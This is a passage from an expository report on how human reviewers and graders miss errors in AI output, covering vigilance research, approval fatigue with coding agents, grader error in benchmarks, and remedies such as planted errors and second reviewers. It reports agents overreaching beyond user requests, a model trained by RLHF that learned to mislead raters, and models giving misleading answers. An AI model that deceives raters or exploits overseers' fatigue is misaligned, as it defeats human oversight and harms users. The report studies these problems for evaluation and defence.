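The search model in *Counting the Bandages* shows how much a reviewer's pace could affect misses. In its main example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an existing error. The table applies this to an eight-hour day of reviewing drafts, 10% of which contain an error, and excludes repair time.

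| Time per draft | Drafts per day | Errors caught | Errors missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 48 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 14% |
| 3 minutes | 160 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 55% |
| 1 minute | 480 | 8.7 | 39.3 | 82% |

A reviewer who spends one minute on each draft catches about twice as many errors per day as one who spends ten, but misses about 60 times as many. A manager who sees only the caught errors would think the faster reviewer was better. The five-minute figure is only an example, but the pattern holds for any search whose first minutes are the most productive.

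Code review has a similar problem. If a software team's reviewers report fewer defects per 100 lines when they read quickly, they may be missing more, or they may be reading quickly because the code is simple and has fewer defects. The team can't tell which from its records, so it would have to plant the same defects in code that people read at different speeds.

See and colleagues also cite a recommendation to limit continuous visual inspection to two hours. This fits poorly with the laboratory results, in which most of the decline in detection comes in the first half hour. Mackworth's experiment more directly supports half-hour turns, since his participants recovered after a break. A two-hour limit may still prevent other kinds of tiredness, but it doesn't guarantee that detection stays level for the full two hours.

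People do better on vigilance tasks when they control the pace, according to one study that Hemmerich and colleagues cite. Reviewers nominally have this control, but they can lose it when work queues up. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who needs 11 hours to verify them. The bank might as well have had a person write the documents, so it has a strong reason to want a shorter check. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, adds that staff who are rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI. Hall and Duffus are offering opinions here rather than measurements of missed errors.

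### The cost of a longer checklist

Each item on a checklist takes time the reviewer could spend looking for other errors. Suppose a reviewer has three minutes per draft. Under the search model, they have a 45% chance of finding an error with no checklist. If they must answer ten items at 15 seconds each, only 30 seconds remain for free search, and the chance of finding an error that way falls to about 10%.

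The checklist can still be worthwhile, but in this example reviewers would have to catch about 39% of all errors through its items just to match free search. They could do so if the items covered half of the errors that occur and reviewers caught about 80% of those. A list that covered only a quarter of the errors would lower the overall catch rate even if reviewers caught every error it covered.

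The checklist in the visual search experiment and the row-by-row scanning taught to aircraft technicians were both associated with fewer misses, but both took much longer. An organisation that adopts such an aid but keeps its old quota may lose some of the benefit. This may explain why an aid that works in a trial works less well in practice.

A reviewer could save time by reading the draft once with all ten items in mind, but would then have to remember the list while following the text, and could forget an item. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether extra memory load also worsens the vigilance decrement.

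### Long outputs and repeated approvals

Shalev points out that checking a long text is harder than spotting a spelling mistake in one sentence. Length also reduces the time available for each fact. The clinical notes that Fox and colleagues used to test AI judges each had about 38 facts to check. A clinician who spent three minutes on such a note would have less than five seconds per fact, including time to look it up.

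AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, produce even more to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list what an overseer might have to follow, including the agent's written reasoning, plans, tool choices and generated content, and argue that it arrives faster than people can review it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything visibly fails. Both works rely on earlier research on automation and don't measure how many errors overseers miss.

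*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. It also describes two systems that differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much reviewing a system will create.

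The best figures on repeated approvals concern coding agents, which write and run code for a user and often ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

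An approval rate doesn't measure how many dangerous commands people miss. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans the same agent presented, which suggests that they look harder at plans, but plans also contain more to disagree with. Many users also don't see every request, since 62% of all users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

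Anthropic also measured misses directly, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of them were recognisable as dangerous.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests. Repetition may not explain this large gap, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The early and late groups were therefore different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers were also working in a test environment where none of their own projects were at risk, and Anthropic published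 the results while making the automated check its default. Even among the early testers, about 83% missed the command, so fatigue can't be the main cause of the misses.

If repetition does lower the catch rate, asking the user about every action could be less safe than asking about some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modeling a tiring reviewer, not by testing people. Anthropic's figures can illustrate the idea. Suppose an agent proposes 100 commands, with five dangerous ones spread evenly among them. If the user reviews them all and catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first half and 5% in the second, they will catch an average of 0.55 dangerous commands. If a filter shows the user only 20 commands, including four of the dangerous ones, and the catch rate stays at 17%, the average rises to 0.68. The gain is small and disappears if the filter lets two more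 dangerous commands through unseen.

People who get fewer approval requests don't necessarily review them more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another group first set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

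The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to 10.9 per person, but the group that set them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, they had approved 133. Their remaining requests also contained a larger share of overreach, because the rules had let five harmless actions run without asking. So the rarity of overreach can't explain why they did worse. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected. Eighteen requests are too few to tire anyone much, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave after hundreds.

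Software practitioners describe a similar load. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Interviewees were also more willing to approve an action that matched what they had asked the agent to do. This shortcut is sensible but offers little protection when a harmful command looks like a normal part of the task.

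### Documents stay on the screen

There is good reason to doubt that vigilance research applies to reviewers. Mackworth's participants watched passively for a signal that disappeared within a second or so, and they had no control over when it came. Anyone who looked away at the wrong moment missed it. A document stays on the screen, so a reviewer can reread it, look something up, take a break or leave it until the next day.

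The vigilance literature supports this objection. People miss fewer signals when the signals last longer, up to about four seconds. In a 1971 review, Broadbent concluded that detection doesn't decline over time when the signals remain in view. A study that Hemmerich and colleagues cite found no loss of sensitivity over time when people read mammograms, which are also still images. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the decline results largely from forcing people to keep watch in a laboratory.

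Tasks that require more thought can also give different results. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* reports that lapses increased over time in a cognitive monitoring task, but that the effect on people's responses was modest. The decline isn't only a laboratory effect, however. Hemmerich and colleagues point to declines in realistic studies of automated driving and in surveillance work, though those jobs still involve watching for events that pass.

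The half-hour curve therefore probably shouldn't be used to predict a reviewer's miss rate. Time per item still matters, because a document that stays on the screen doesn't help a reviewer who has to move on to the next one. Control over the pace can even add misses, since a reviewer who expects a draft to be sound can approve it in seconds. Reviewers could also still shift towards a stricter threshold, because people can learn from any kind of material that errors are rare.

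Approving permission requests falls somewhere between watching a clock and reviewing a document. The requests stay on the screen until the user answers, yet most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. People may therefore miss more errors the longer they spend on short, repetitive approvals, even if this doesn't happen with long documents.

In several experiments with complex displays, people's performance declined little or not at all over several hours, but they missed many signals throughout. The programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues studied didn't have to catch a fleeting signal, and they still failed to fix most of the silent defects.

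## What do missed errors do to evaluation results?

When graders miss errors, an AI system's score no longer reflects how often the system is wrong. Developers and buyers use these scores to compare systems, and developers also use graders' marks to train new models. Missed errors don't affect every system's score equally, so they can also distort comparisons.

### How misses change a measured error rate

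Graders flag the errors they catch, plus some sound outputs by mistake. The error rate they report, or apparent rate, is therefore

apparent rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate

Suppose graders wrongly flag 3% of sound outputs and usually catch 60% of errors. Model A makes errors in 10% of its outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, the graders flag 60 of its 100 errors and 27 of its 900 sound outputs, so its apparent error rate is 8.7%. Two other models are also in the table.

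| Model | True error rate | Catch rate | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 8.7% |
| B | 5% | 60% | 5.85% |
| B, if its errors are harder to see | 5% | 40% | 4.85% |
| C | 8% | 30% | 5.2% |

A makes twice as many errors as B but appears to make only about one and a half times as many. The graders miss more errors in A's output than they falsely flag, so A looks better than it is, while B looks slightly worse. With these graders, missed errors and false alarms cancel out at a true error rate of about 7%.

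If B's errors are harder to see and the graders catch only 40% of them, its apparent error rate falls to 4.85%. That is close to the truth, but only by luck. This situation is plausible because a model that has stopped making obvious mistakes may still make subtle ones. Differences in how visible the errors are can even reverse a ranking. C makes more errors than B, but if the graders catch 30% of C's errors and 60% of B's, C looks better.

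False alarms matter more as errors become rarer, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content that breaks a platform's rules. With the graders above, a model that halves its error rate from 2% to 1% appears to improve only from 4.1% to 3.6%, and even a perfect model would appear to err 3% of the time. Graders who miss errors but hardly ever raise false alarms make the error rate look too low. If they catch a fifth of errors and never flag sound work, a model that is wrong 5% of the time appears to be wrong 1% of the time. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines an LLM judge with about that catch rate, concludes that a flag rate near zero gives almost no information about the true error rate.

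### Correcting the measured rate

Rearranging the formula gives the true error rate:

true error rate = (apparent rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For model A, the corrected error rate is (8.7% − 3%) / (60% − 3%), or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges, and the same arithmetic works for human graders. The correction is exact if we know how often graders flag faulty outputs and how often they flag sound ones, and it requires the first rate to be higher than the second.

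To measure how often graders catch faults and how often they raise false alarms, someone has to give them outputs whose faults are already known. Guo (2026) did this in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, an audit of image-recognition benchmarks. One annotator examined 200 images, reached a decision on 143, and judged 41% of those to be mislabeled. On control images with known answers, the same annotator caught 10 of 14 wrong labels (71%) and raised no false alarms. Dividing 41% by that catch rate gives a corrected share of wrong labels of 57%. With so few controls, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

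When errors are rare, evaluators need to know the false alarm rate very precisely. Suppose the graders wrongly flag six of 200 error-free test outputs. The observed rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 1.4% and 6.4%. Correcting model B's apparent error rate of 5.85% could then give anything from zero to 7.6%.

A single accuracy figure can't replace the two rates. Asgari and colleagues describe an LLM judge that, using a model-written rubric, caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of sound ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a validation set in which 90% of the reports were flawed, and 52% on one in which half were. Researchers often build validation sets by planting errors, so they can easily mistake a rubric that rejects almost everything for a good one.

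Both rates must also apply to the outputs being graded. Suppose an evaluator measures the 60% catch rate on A's errors and uses it to correct B's score, but the graders catch only 40% of B's errors. The correction changes B's apparent error rate from 4.85% to 3.2%, which is further from the true 5% than the uncorrected figure, and makes A appear to have three times as many errors as B.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this while using LLM judges to compare two small models. On biology questions, one judge's catch rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 38 percentage points for one model's answers but by only nine for the other's. Correcting a score means dividing by this gap, and dividing by 0.09 magnifies any error in the numerator more than tenfold. When Fiedler used rates measured on one model to correct both scores, one of the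 biology comparisons confidently favoured the wrong model. Measuring the rates separately for each model is safer but requires many more outputs with known answers.

Researchers don't always have that option. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. The test set for its automated classifier contained no pairs of human reviews, so the researchers had to assume that the classifier's error rates on those pairs matched its error rates on the test set.

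### How often expert graders agree

Many teams check whether their graders agree instead of measuring how many errors they catch. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) explains that agreement is appealing because teams can calculate it without knowing the right answers, and that they often treat it as a stand-in for the truth.

In *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, experts from 44 occupations compared pieces of work without being told whether a person or an AI model had produced them. They ranked each piece as a whole rather than scoring it against a rubric, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and the experts made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would be right about 82% of the time. But they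 also considered style and format, on which competent people can reasonably differ, so some disagreements may not have been mistakes.

In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, physicians judged whether a model's reply met a given rubric item. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. They marked items as met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would still agree in about 65% of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.36. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the original HealthBench paper gives a lower range of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians, perhaps because it calculated agreement differently.

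Few of the disagreements came from unusually strict or lenient physicians, as differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks. Differences between rubric items accounted for 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians agreed on clearly good or bad replies and disagreed on borderline ones. They were much more likely to disagree when the patient's question was ambiguous or lacked context, but no more likely when the medicine itself was uncertain. Supplying the missing context might therefore reduce disagreement, though the lack of it explained only about 3% of the variation.

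Agreement can be far higher when graders check facts. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, graders agreed 99.8% of the time on rubric items such as whether a calculated value was within a stated tolerance. Agreement can also be lower, as in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), where graders wrote their own rubrics and scored answers to business cases independently. Only 46.7% of pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

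### Misses that graders share

Even without a shared rubric, high agreement can hide a low catch rate if some errors are hard for everyone to see. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors, 40 of them obvious and 60 subtle. Each of two graders catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and neither flags any correct output. On average, each catches 42 errors, and the other also catches 33 of those. They give the same verdict on 98% of the outputs, with a kappa of 0.78, but each misses 58% of the errors.

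Comparing the two sets of flags makes the graders look better than they are. The second grader caught 33 of the first grader's 42 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 79%, almost twice the true rate of 42%. The estimate would be fair if all errors were equally hard to find, but the first grader caught mostly easy ones.

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found a similar problem when medical professionals, students and AI researchers checked chatbot answers to medical questions section by section. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 85% of the time, but nearly always when they agreed, it was that a section contained no error. There were only six cases in which all the annotators who saw a section agreed that it contained an error.

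Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then separately re-examined 834 sections. The annotators had disagreed about most of these, or an LLM judge had flagged them. An individual annotator had caught only about 20% of the errors that either group confirmed. The new labels also made the LLM judge look much more accurate. Judged by the annotators' labels on the sections where they had agreed, only 2% of its flags were correct. Adding the re-examined sections raised that figure to 90%. A team that relied on the annotators' agreement would have rejected the judge for raising false alarms when many of its flags were correct.

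The 20% figure probably exaggerates how much the annotators missed. The re-examiners could see comments from the annotators and the LLM judge, which may have swayed them. They also counted some problems, such as bad citations and missing information, that the annotators' instructions had largely left out. Two fact-checkers gave the same verdict only 67% of the time, and two medical experts only 81%. But most errors that neither the annotators nor the judge noticed never reached the re-examiners, which would make the annotators look better than they were.

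### Errors in the answer key

Evaluators often treat human labels as the truth, so a mistake in a label affects every score based on it. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by Timm, Struppek and colleagues, experts labelled 600 AI responses by whether an attempted jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) had worked. When two experts labelled the same response, they agreed well (a kappa of 0.80). An automated evaluator disagreed with the experts' labels on 84 responses, so reviewers labelled those again without seeing either verdict.

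The second pass changed 18 of the 84 labels. The experts had wrongly counted 16 failed jailbreaks as successes and missed two that had worked. They had recorded five successes in 100 responses from GPT-5.5, and the second pass reversed all five. Across all the models, the evaluator's miss rate fell from 28.5% to 23.6%, although its verdicts hadn't changed.

Nobody re-examined the other 516 responses, where the evaluator and the experts agreed. The review could therefore raise agreement but not lower it, and agreement rose from 86% to 89%. Some of the 516 shared verdicts may also be wrong. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) makes the same point about its own re-check of disagreements, and warns against treating the higher accuracy as the true figure yet. Relabelling a random sample of the agreed cases would help to estimate how many are wrong.

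Reviewing flagged items is still an efficient way to find bad labels. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a panel of AI models flagged 363 labels in a test of whether a system can tell which meaning a word has in a sentence. People reviewed those labels and corrected 211 of them.

Documents written by experts can be poor answer keys too. Fox and colleagues compared clinicians' notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, 56% of all discrepancies, including minor ones, were missing facts. In others, the clinician had turned a tentative remark, such as "i think you've got a little contusion", into a definite diagnosis. A clinician can reasonably leave some facts out of a short note, so not every discrepancy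 is a clinical mistake. But if an evaluator uses such a note as the answer key, an AI system that omits the same fact loses no marks, and one that records it correctly may lose marks for adding it.

Bad labels can accumulate in benchmarks meant to be hard. Developers often build these by keeping the questions that current models get wrong, but a model's correct answer also counts as wrong if the label is wrong. Guo measured this effect in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. About 11% of the labels in its validation set were wrong, but the share rose to 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers "failed". In ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built from such failures, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers.

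Audits of other benchmarks have found faults in the tests as well as the labels. In SWE-Bench, AI systems repair real software, and automatic tests check whether each repair works. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes an audit that added tests and found that the benchmark had accepted some incorrect repairs. Mistakes can also spread, because developers often build new benchmarks from old ones and copy the errors along with the labels, as Land (2026) notes in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.

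Rechecking labels can overstate the number of errors if the checkers flag correct labels as wrong. *M4FC* (2025) describes a fact-checking dataset whose labels were checked by paid annotators. Counting a label as correct only when both annotators accepted it made errors look far more common than they were. When the researchers checked the whole test set themselves, they found that only 0.7% of its labels were wrong.

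### Do corrected labels change the rankings?

Correcting the labels often changes models' scores more than their ranking. When Guo accepted the corrected labels for ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images alongside the original ones, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. On the images that had a corrected label, counting only that label raised its accuracy from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit for right answers that had been marked wrong but lost credit for wrong answers that had matched a bad label. None of the top ten models moved more than two places.

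*KnowVis* (2026), a test of image generators, found similarly small changes. After people corrected the mistakes they found in an automated judge's verdicts, none of the five models moved more than one place in the ranking. The reported correlation between the rankings before and after the corrections implies that only one pair of adjacent models swapped places.

Those results are reassuring when one model is well ahead, but less so when two are close. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* cites an audit of tests for turning questions into database queries, where corrections did change the ranking of methods. According to *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), removing faulty tasks can also move individual models' scores in different directions, so the average change in scores doesn't show how much a leaderboard would shift.

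### How graders' misses affect training

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more answers like the ones they rated highly. If the raters miss an error, training rewards the answer that contains it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing people that it was right but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the passages and 18.3% for the programs. The model had learned to produce what the raters approved of, though nobody had trained it to deceive them.

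This can happen even while training makes a model more accurate. Suppose, for example, that half of a model's answers are right, 40% contain an obvious error and 10% contain a convincing one. Graders accept 97% of the right answers, 20% of those with an obvious error and 80% of those with a convincing error. Each round of training makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often graders accept it.

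| | Right | Obvious error | Convincing error | Catch rate | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 68% | 35.5% |
| After one round | 75.2% | 12.4% | 12.4% | 50% | 14.7% |
| After two rounds | 85.5% | 2.9% | 11.6% | 32% | 7.2% |

The model's true error rate falls from 50% to 14.5%, but convincing errors are slightly more common than at the start and make up most of the errors that remain. The graders are as skilled as before, yet their catch rate has fallen by more than half. Someone who corrected the final apparent rate using the catch rate measured before training would get 6.5%, less than half the true rate. Real training could also teach the model to make its errors more convincing, which this example leaves out.

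Later work also suggests that a model's ratings can rise while it becomes less truthful. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, however, the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. This experiment measured satisfaction, not error detection, so it doesn't show that raters looked for these faults and missed them.

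Replacing people's ratings with a rubric doesn't remove the problem. Asgari and colleagues cite research in which model-written rubrics rewarded dishonest answers to impossible tasks.

Errors in benchmark labels may also influence training. Land tested reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences and often supply the ratings used in training. One agreed with 78% of the labels that Land's method had identified as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. Land considers this consistent with the model having seen the benchmark's answers or been tuned too closely to the benchmark. If so, the model scored well on those questions by repeating errors in the answer key.

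## What raises the share of errors caught?

Reviewers can catch more errors by getting better at noticing them or by flagging outputs on weaker evidence. Expecting errors more often can affect both. The two remedies with the best evidence are a second reviewer who works separately and a tool that shows the reviewer the information needed to check the output. Several other remedies mainly make reviewers flag more outputs, including more outputs without errors. Most of the experiments used pictures, so they suggest which remedies are worth trying on AI-written text but don't show that those remedies will work.

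### Planting errors among real work

If people miss errors because errors are rare, planting more of them should help. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets in visual search. According to Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, these included having two people search together, making people answer more slowly, and mixing common targets with rare ones. Detection of rare targets improved only when the researchers interrupted the work with bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, and false alarms also rose.

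In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), participants searched 1,000 simulated X-rays of luggage, 2% of which contained a target. Between these, they saw ten bursts of 40 extra pictures, half of them with a target, and learned after each extra picture whether they had been right. They no longer missed a larger share of the rare targets than of the common ones, but their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, so they had mostly become more willing to flag a picture. The bursts added 40% to the number of pictures, and their effect fades within a few dozen pictures. In two later studies, of cytologists and airport screeners, bursts improved sensitivity as well.

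Chen and Howe also mention a partial success that Peltier and Becker leave out. People found a rare tool more often when another kind of tool was common. But a water bottle in 44% of the pictures didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues scattered planted targets through the work instead of grouping them. In four experiments, students looked for letters among similar-looking ones, with each target letter in 10% of the ordinary displays. In the fourth experiment, they caught 68.7% of the ordinary targets without planted displays and 74.4% with them. False alarms stayed below 2% and did not detectably rise.

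The apparent gain in sensitivity rests on weak evidence because false alarms were so rare. If the false alarm rate starts at 1%, loosening the threshold enough to raise the catch rate by the same amount would raise false alarms only to about 1.6%. Eye tracking in the third experiment is better evidence. With planted displays, the share of targets that people missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share that they looked at but failed to recognise did not detectably change. People didn't examine more letters overall, but they looked first at letters that resembled the planted targets.

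When participants were looking for both Ts and Os but every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Likewise, a health system that planted only wrong doses might train its clinicians to find wrong doses but not other errors.

Chen and Howe tested planted targets in a setup modelled on breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In one arrangement, two volunteers searched every image. In the other, only one did, and used the effort saved to search added images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The volunteers knew about the added images, as radiologists would have to. Catches and false alarms both tended to rise, but sensitivity showed no convincing gain, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

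This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because one reader with planted targets did about as well as two readers without them. Both arrangements involved the same number of images but not the same time. In the first experiment, people took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target when planted targets were common, and 13.5 seconds when no targets were planted. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, so a modest difference in sensitivity could have gone unnoticed.

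To raise the share of faulty drafts from 2% to 44%, an organisation would have to plant 75 faulty drafts for every 100 real ones, giving reviewers 75% more drafts to check. Raising the share to 10% would take about nine for every 100.

Many countries require airports to use software that projects fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they spot one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with such a system detected more threats than airports without it, although much of the performance data is secret. Wolfe told the Boston radio station WBUR (2011) that planting more fake weapons would help screeners find more real ones but would also lengthen the queues. A less disruptive idea was a "booster shot", a warm-up of several minutes with frequent targets and feedback, which had worked in the laboratory.

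### Feedback on rare errors

Feedback seems to help when errors are common and to backfire when they are rare. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that after people worked through a set with few diseased lesions and received feedback, they became less willing to flag lesions in the next set. *When experience does not promote expertise*, which tested security professionals on fake identity documents, found no support for feedback as a remedy. Both results fit the larger shift in threshold that Caruso and colleagues found in experiments with constant feedback.

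The Python users in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more silent defects after they saw how their first three tasks had turned out. Four of their six tasks contained a defect, so much of the feedback was about errors. A clinician who got feedback on every draft would mostly hear that the draft had been fine. Organisations that want to give feedback should probably concentrate on errors the reviewer missed.

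In the fourth experiment by Becker and colleagues, planted targets helped even without feedback. The group that received feedback caught 75.1% of targets overall, and the group without it caught 68.0%. But the gap was not reliably larger in the part of the session with planted displays than in the rest, so the feedback group may have been better at the task anyway.

### Asking for the most suspicious item

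Another approach is to ask people which item looks most like a target, instead of whether a target is present. Participants in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* did this for every display, and the rarity of targets had a much smaller effect on the share they missed. The drawback, as Becker and colleagues point out, is that people pick an item even when there is no target. When other researchers added a second question, whether the chosen item was a target, people again missed a larger share of rare targets.

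Together, the two results suggest that the first question improves search but doesn't change the decision threshold. With AI-drafted replies, a form could ask the clinician to name the claim most likely to be wrong and look it up. This would add one lookup per draft, but the clinician could still find the ibuprofen sentence and excuse it. A rule that sends certain findings to a pharmacist, whatever the clinician thinks of them, might address that problem.

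### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). Independence is a strong assumption, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch.

Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, tested how far misses are random by showing people the same displays twice. If P₁ and P₂ are the miss rates on the two occasions, and P₁₂ is the share of targets missed both times, the share of targets that a person would miss every time is

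d = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂)

In a simple letter search, the share of misses that were repeatable was close to zero, so a second look would catch most of what the first had missed. Other tasks produce repeatable misses, which *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe, 2026) attributes to the target itself. If that is right, different people will tend to miss the same targets.

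The same formula applies to two reviewers. Suppose each misses 40% of errors and both miss the same 28%. Then d is 0.12/0.48, or 25%. A quarter of the errors are undetectable to both reviewers, and each misses a random fifth of the rest. A third reviewer of the same kind would lower the combined miss rate only to about 26%, and adding more could not bring it below 25%. The faulty explanation of meiosis in *EduPanel* was one of these undetectable errors, since all 12 experts accepted it.

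*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) compared individuals with pairs in a task that imitated mammogram reading. Participants looked for a rare letter in 320 blurred images, which they sharpened bit by bit with the mouse. In the first experiment, the members of a pair couldn't see each other's marks. The table compares the results with two studies of real mammography, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* and *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*. The last column shows what two readers would catch if their misses were independent and a flag from either reader counted.

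| | One reader caught | Two readers caught | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymek's letter search | 40% | 71% | 64% |
| Eight radiologists | 63.9% | 68.6% | 87% |
| Screening of 28,636 women | 87.8% | 94.8% | 98.5% |

Cymek's pairs caught more errors than predicted because their members individually caught somewhat more than the people who worked alone, though that difference could be chance. The two members caught about 50% and 46% of errors, which would give 73% together if their misses were independent, close to the 71% the pairs achieved. Pairs also spent nearly twice as long per image and averaged 3.0 false alarms, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

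The radiologists gained much less. One likely reason is that both readers missed the same cancers, though some cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram. Readers also discussed their disagreements and could dismiss a cancer that one of them had flagged. In both studies, double reading led to about four extra referrals for every extra cancer found. That many extra checks may be justified to find a cancer, but would be a lot to find a clumsy sentence.

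A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers look for different errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) cites an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each searched for a different kind than when one person searched for all kinds. For drafted replies, one reviewer could check every medicine against the patient's record while the other looks for missing advice.

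### When reviewers rely on each other

People sometimes put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. When two reviewers check the same output in turn, each may rely on the other to find the errors.

Cymek's first experiment found no sign of this when reviewers couldn't see each other's marks. In the second, the later reviewer saw marks supposedly from a partner but actually scripted to make that partner look highly reliable. These reviewers spent less time searching than those in the first position, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. Pairs again found more targets than individuals did, so the second inspection still helped even though relying on a partner reduced effort.

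The risk may be greater with documents. Cymek describes an earlier study in which people checked a document for errors after someone else had reviewed it. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer had been highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer had been less reliable. In two aviation studies, pairs who monitored an autopilot together detected no more failures than individuals did.

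A machine can have the same effect as a reliable colleague. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students inspected pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had apparently already marked. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session, then missed five. Students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students working alone found 4.2.

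Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and took their time. The students who worked after the robot seem to have paid less attention to the defects they looked at. An organisation that logs whether reviewers opened a document, or how long they kept it open, could therefore miss a drop in attention.

It seems best to have the second reviewer work without seeing the first one's marks, whether those come from a person or an AI system, and to compare the two sets afterwards. Combining several AI checkers can also help. The AI systems that Litvak tested missed partly different planted errors, so together they caught more than any single system did. Nobody counted that test's false alarms, which a person would have to sort through.

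### Putting the evidence in front of the reviewer

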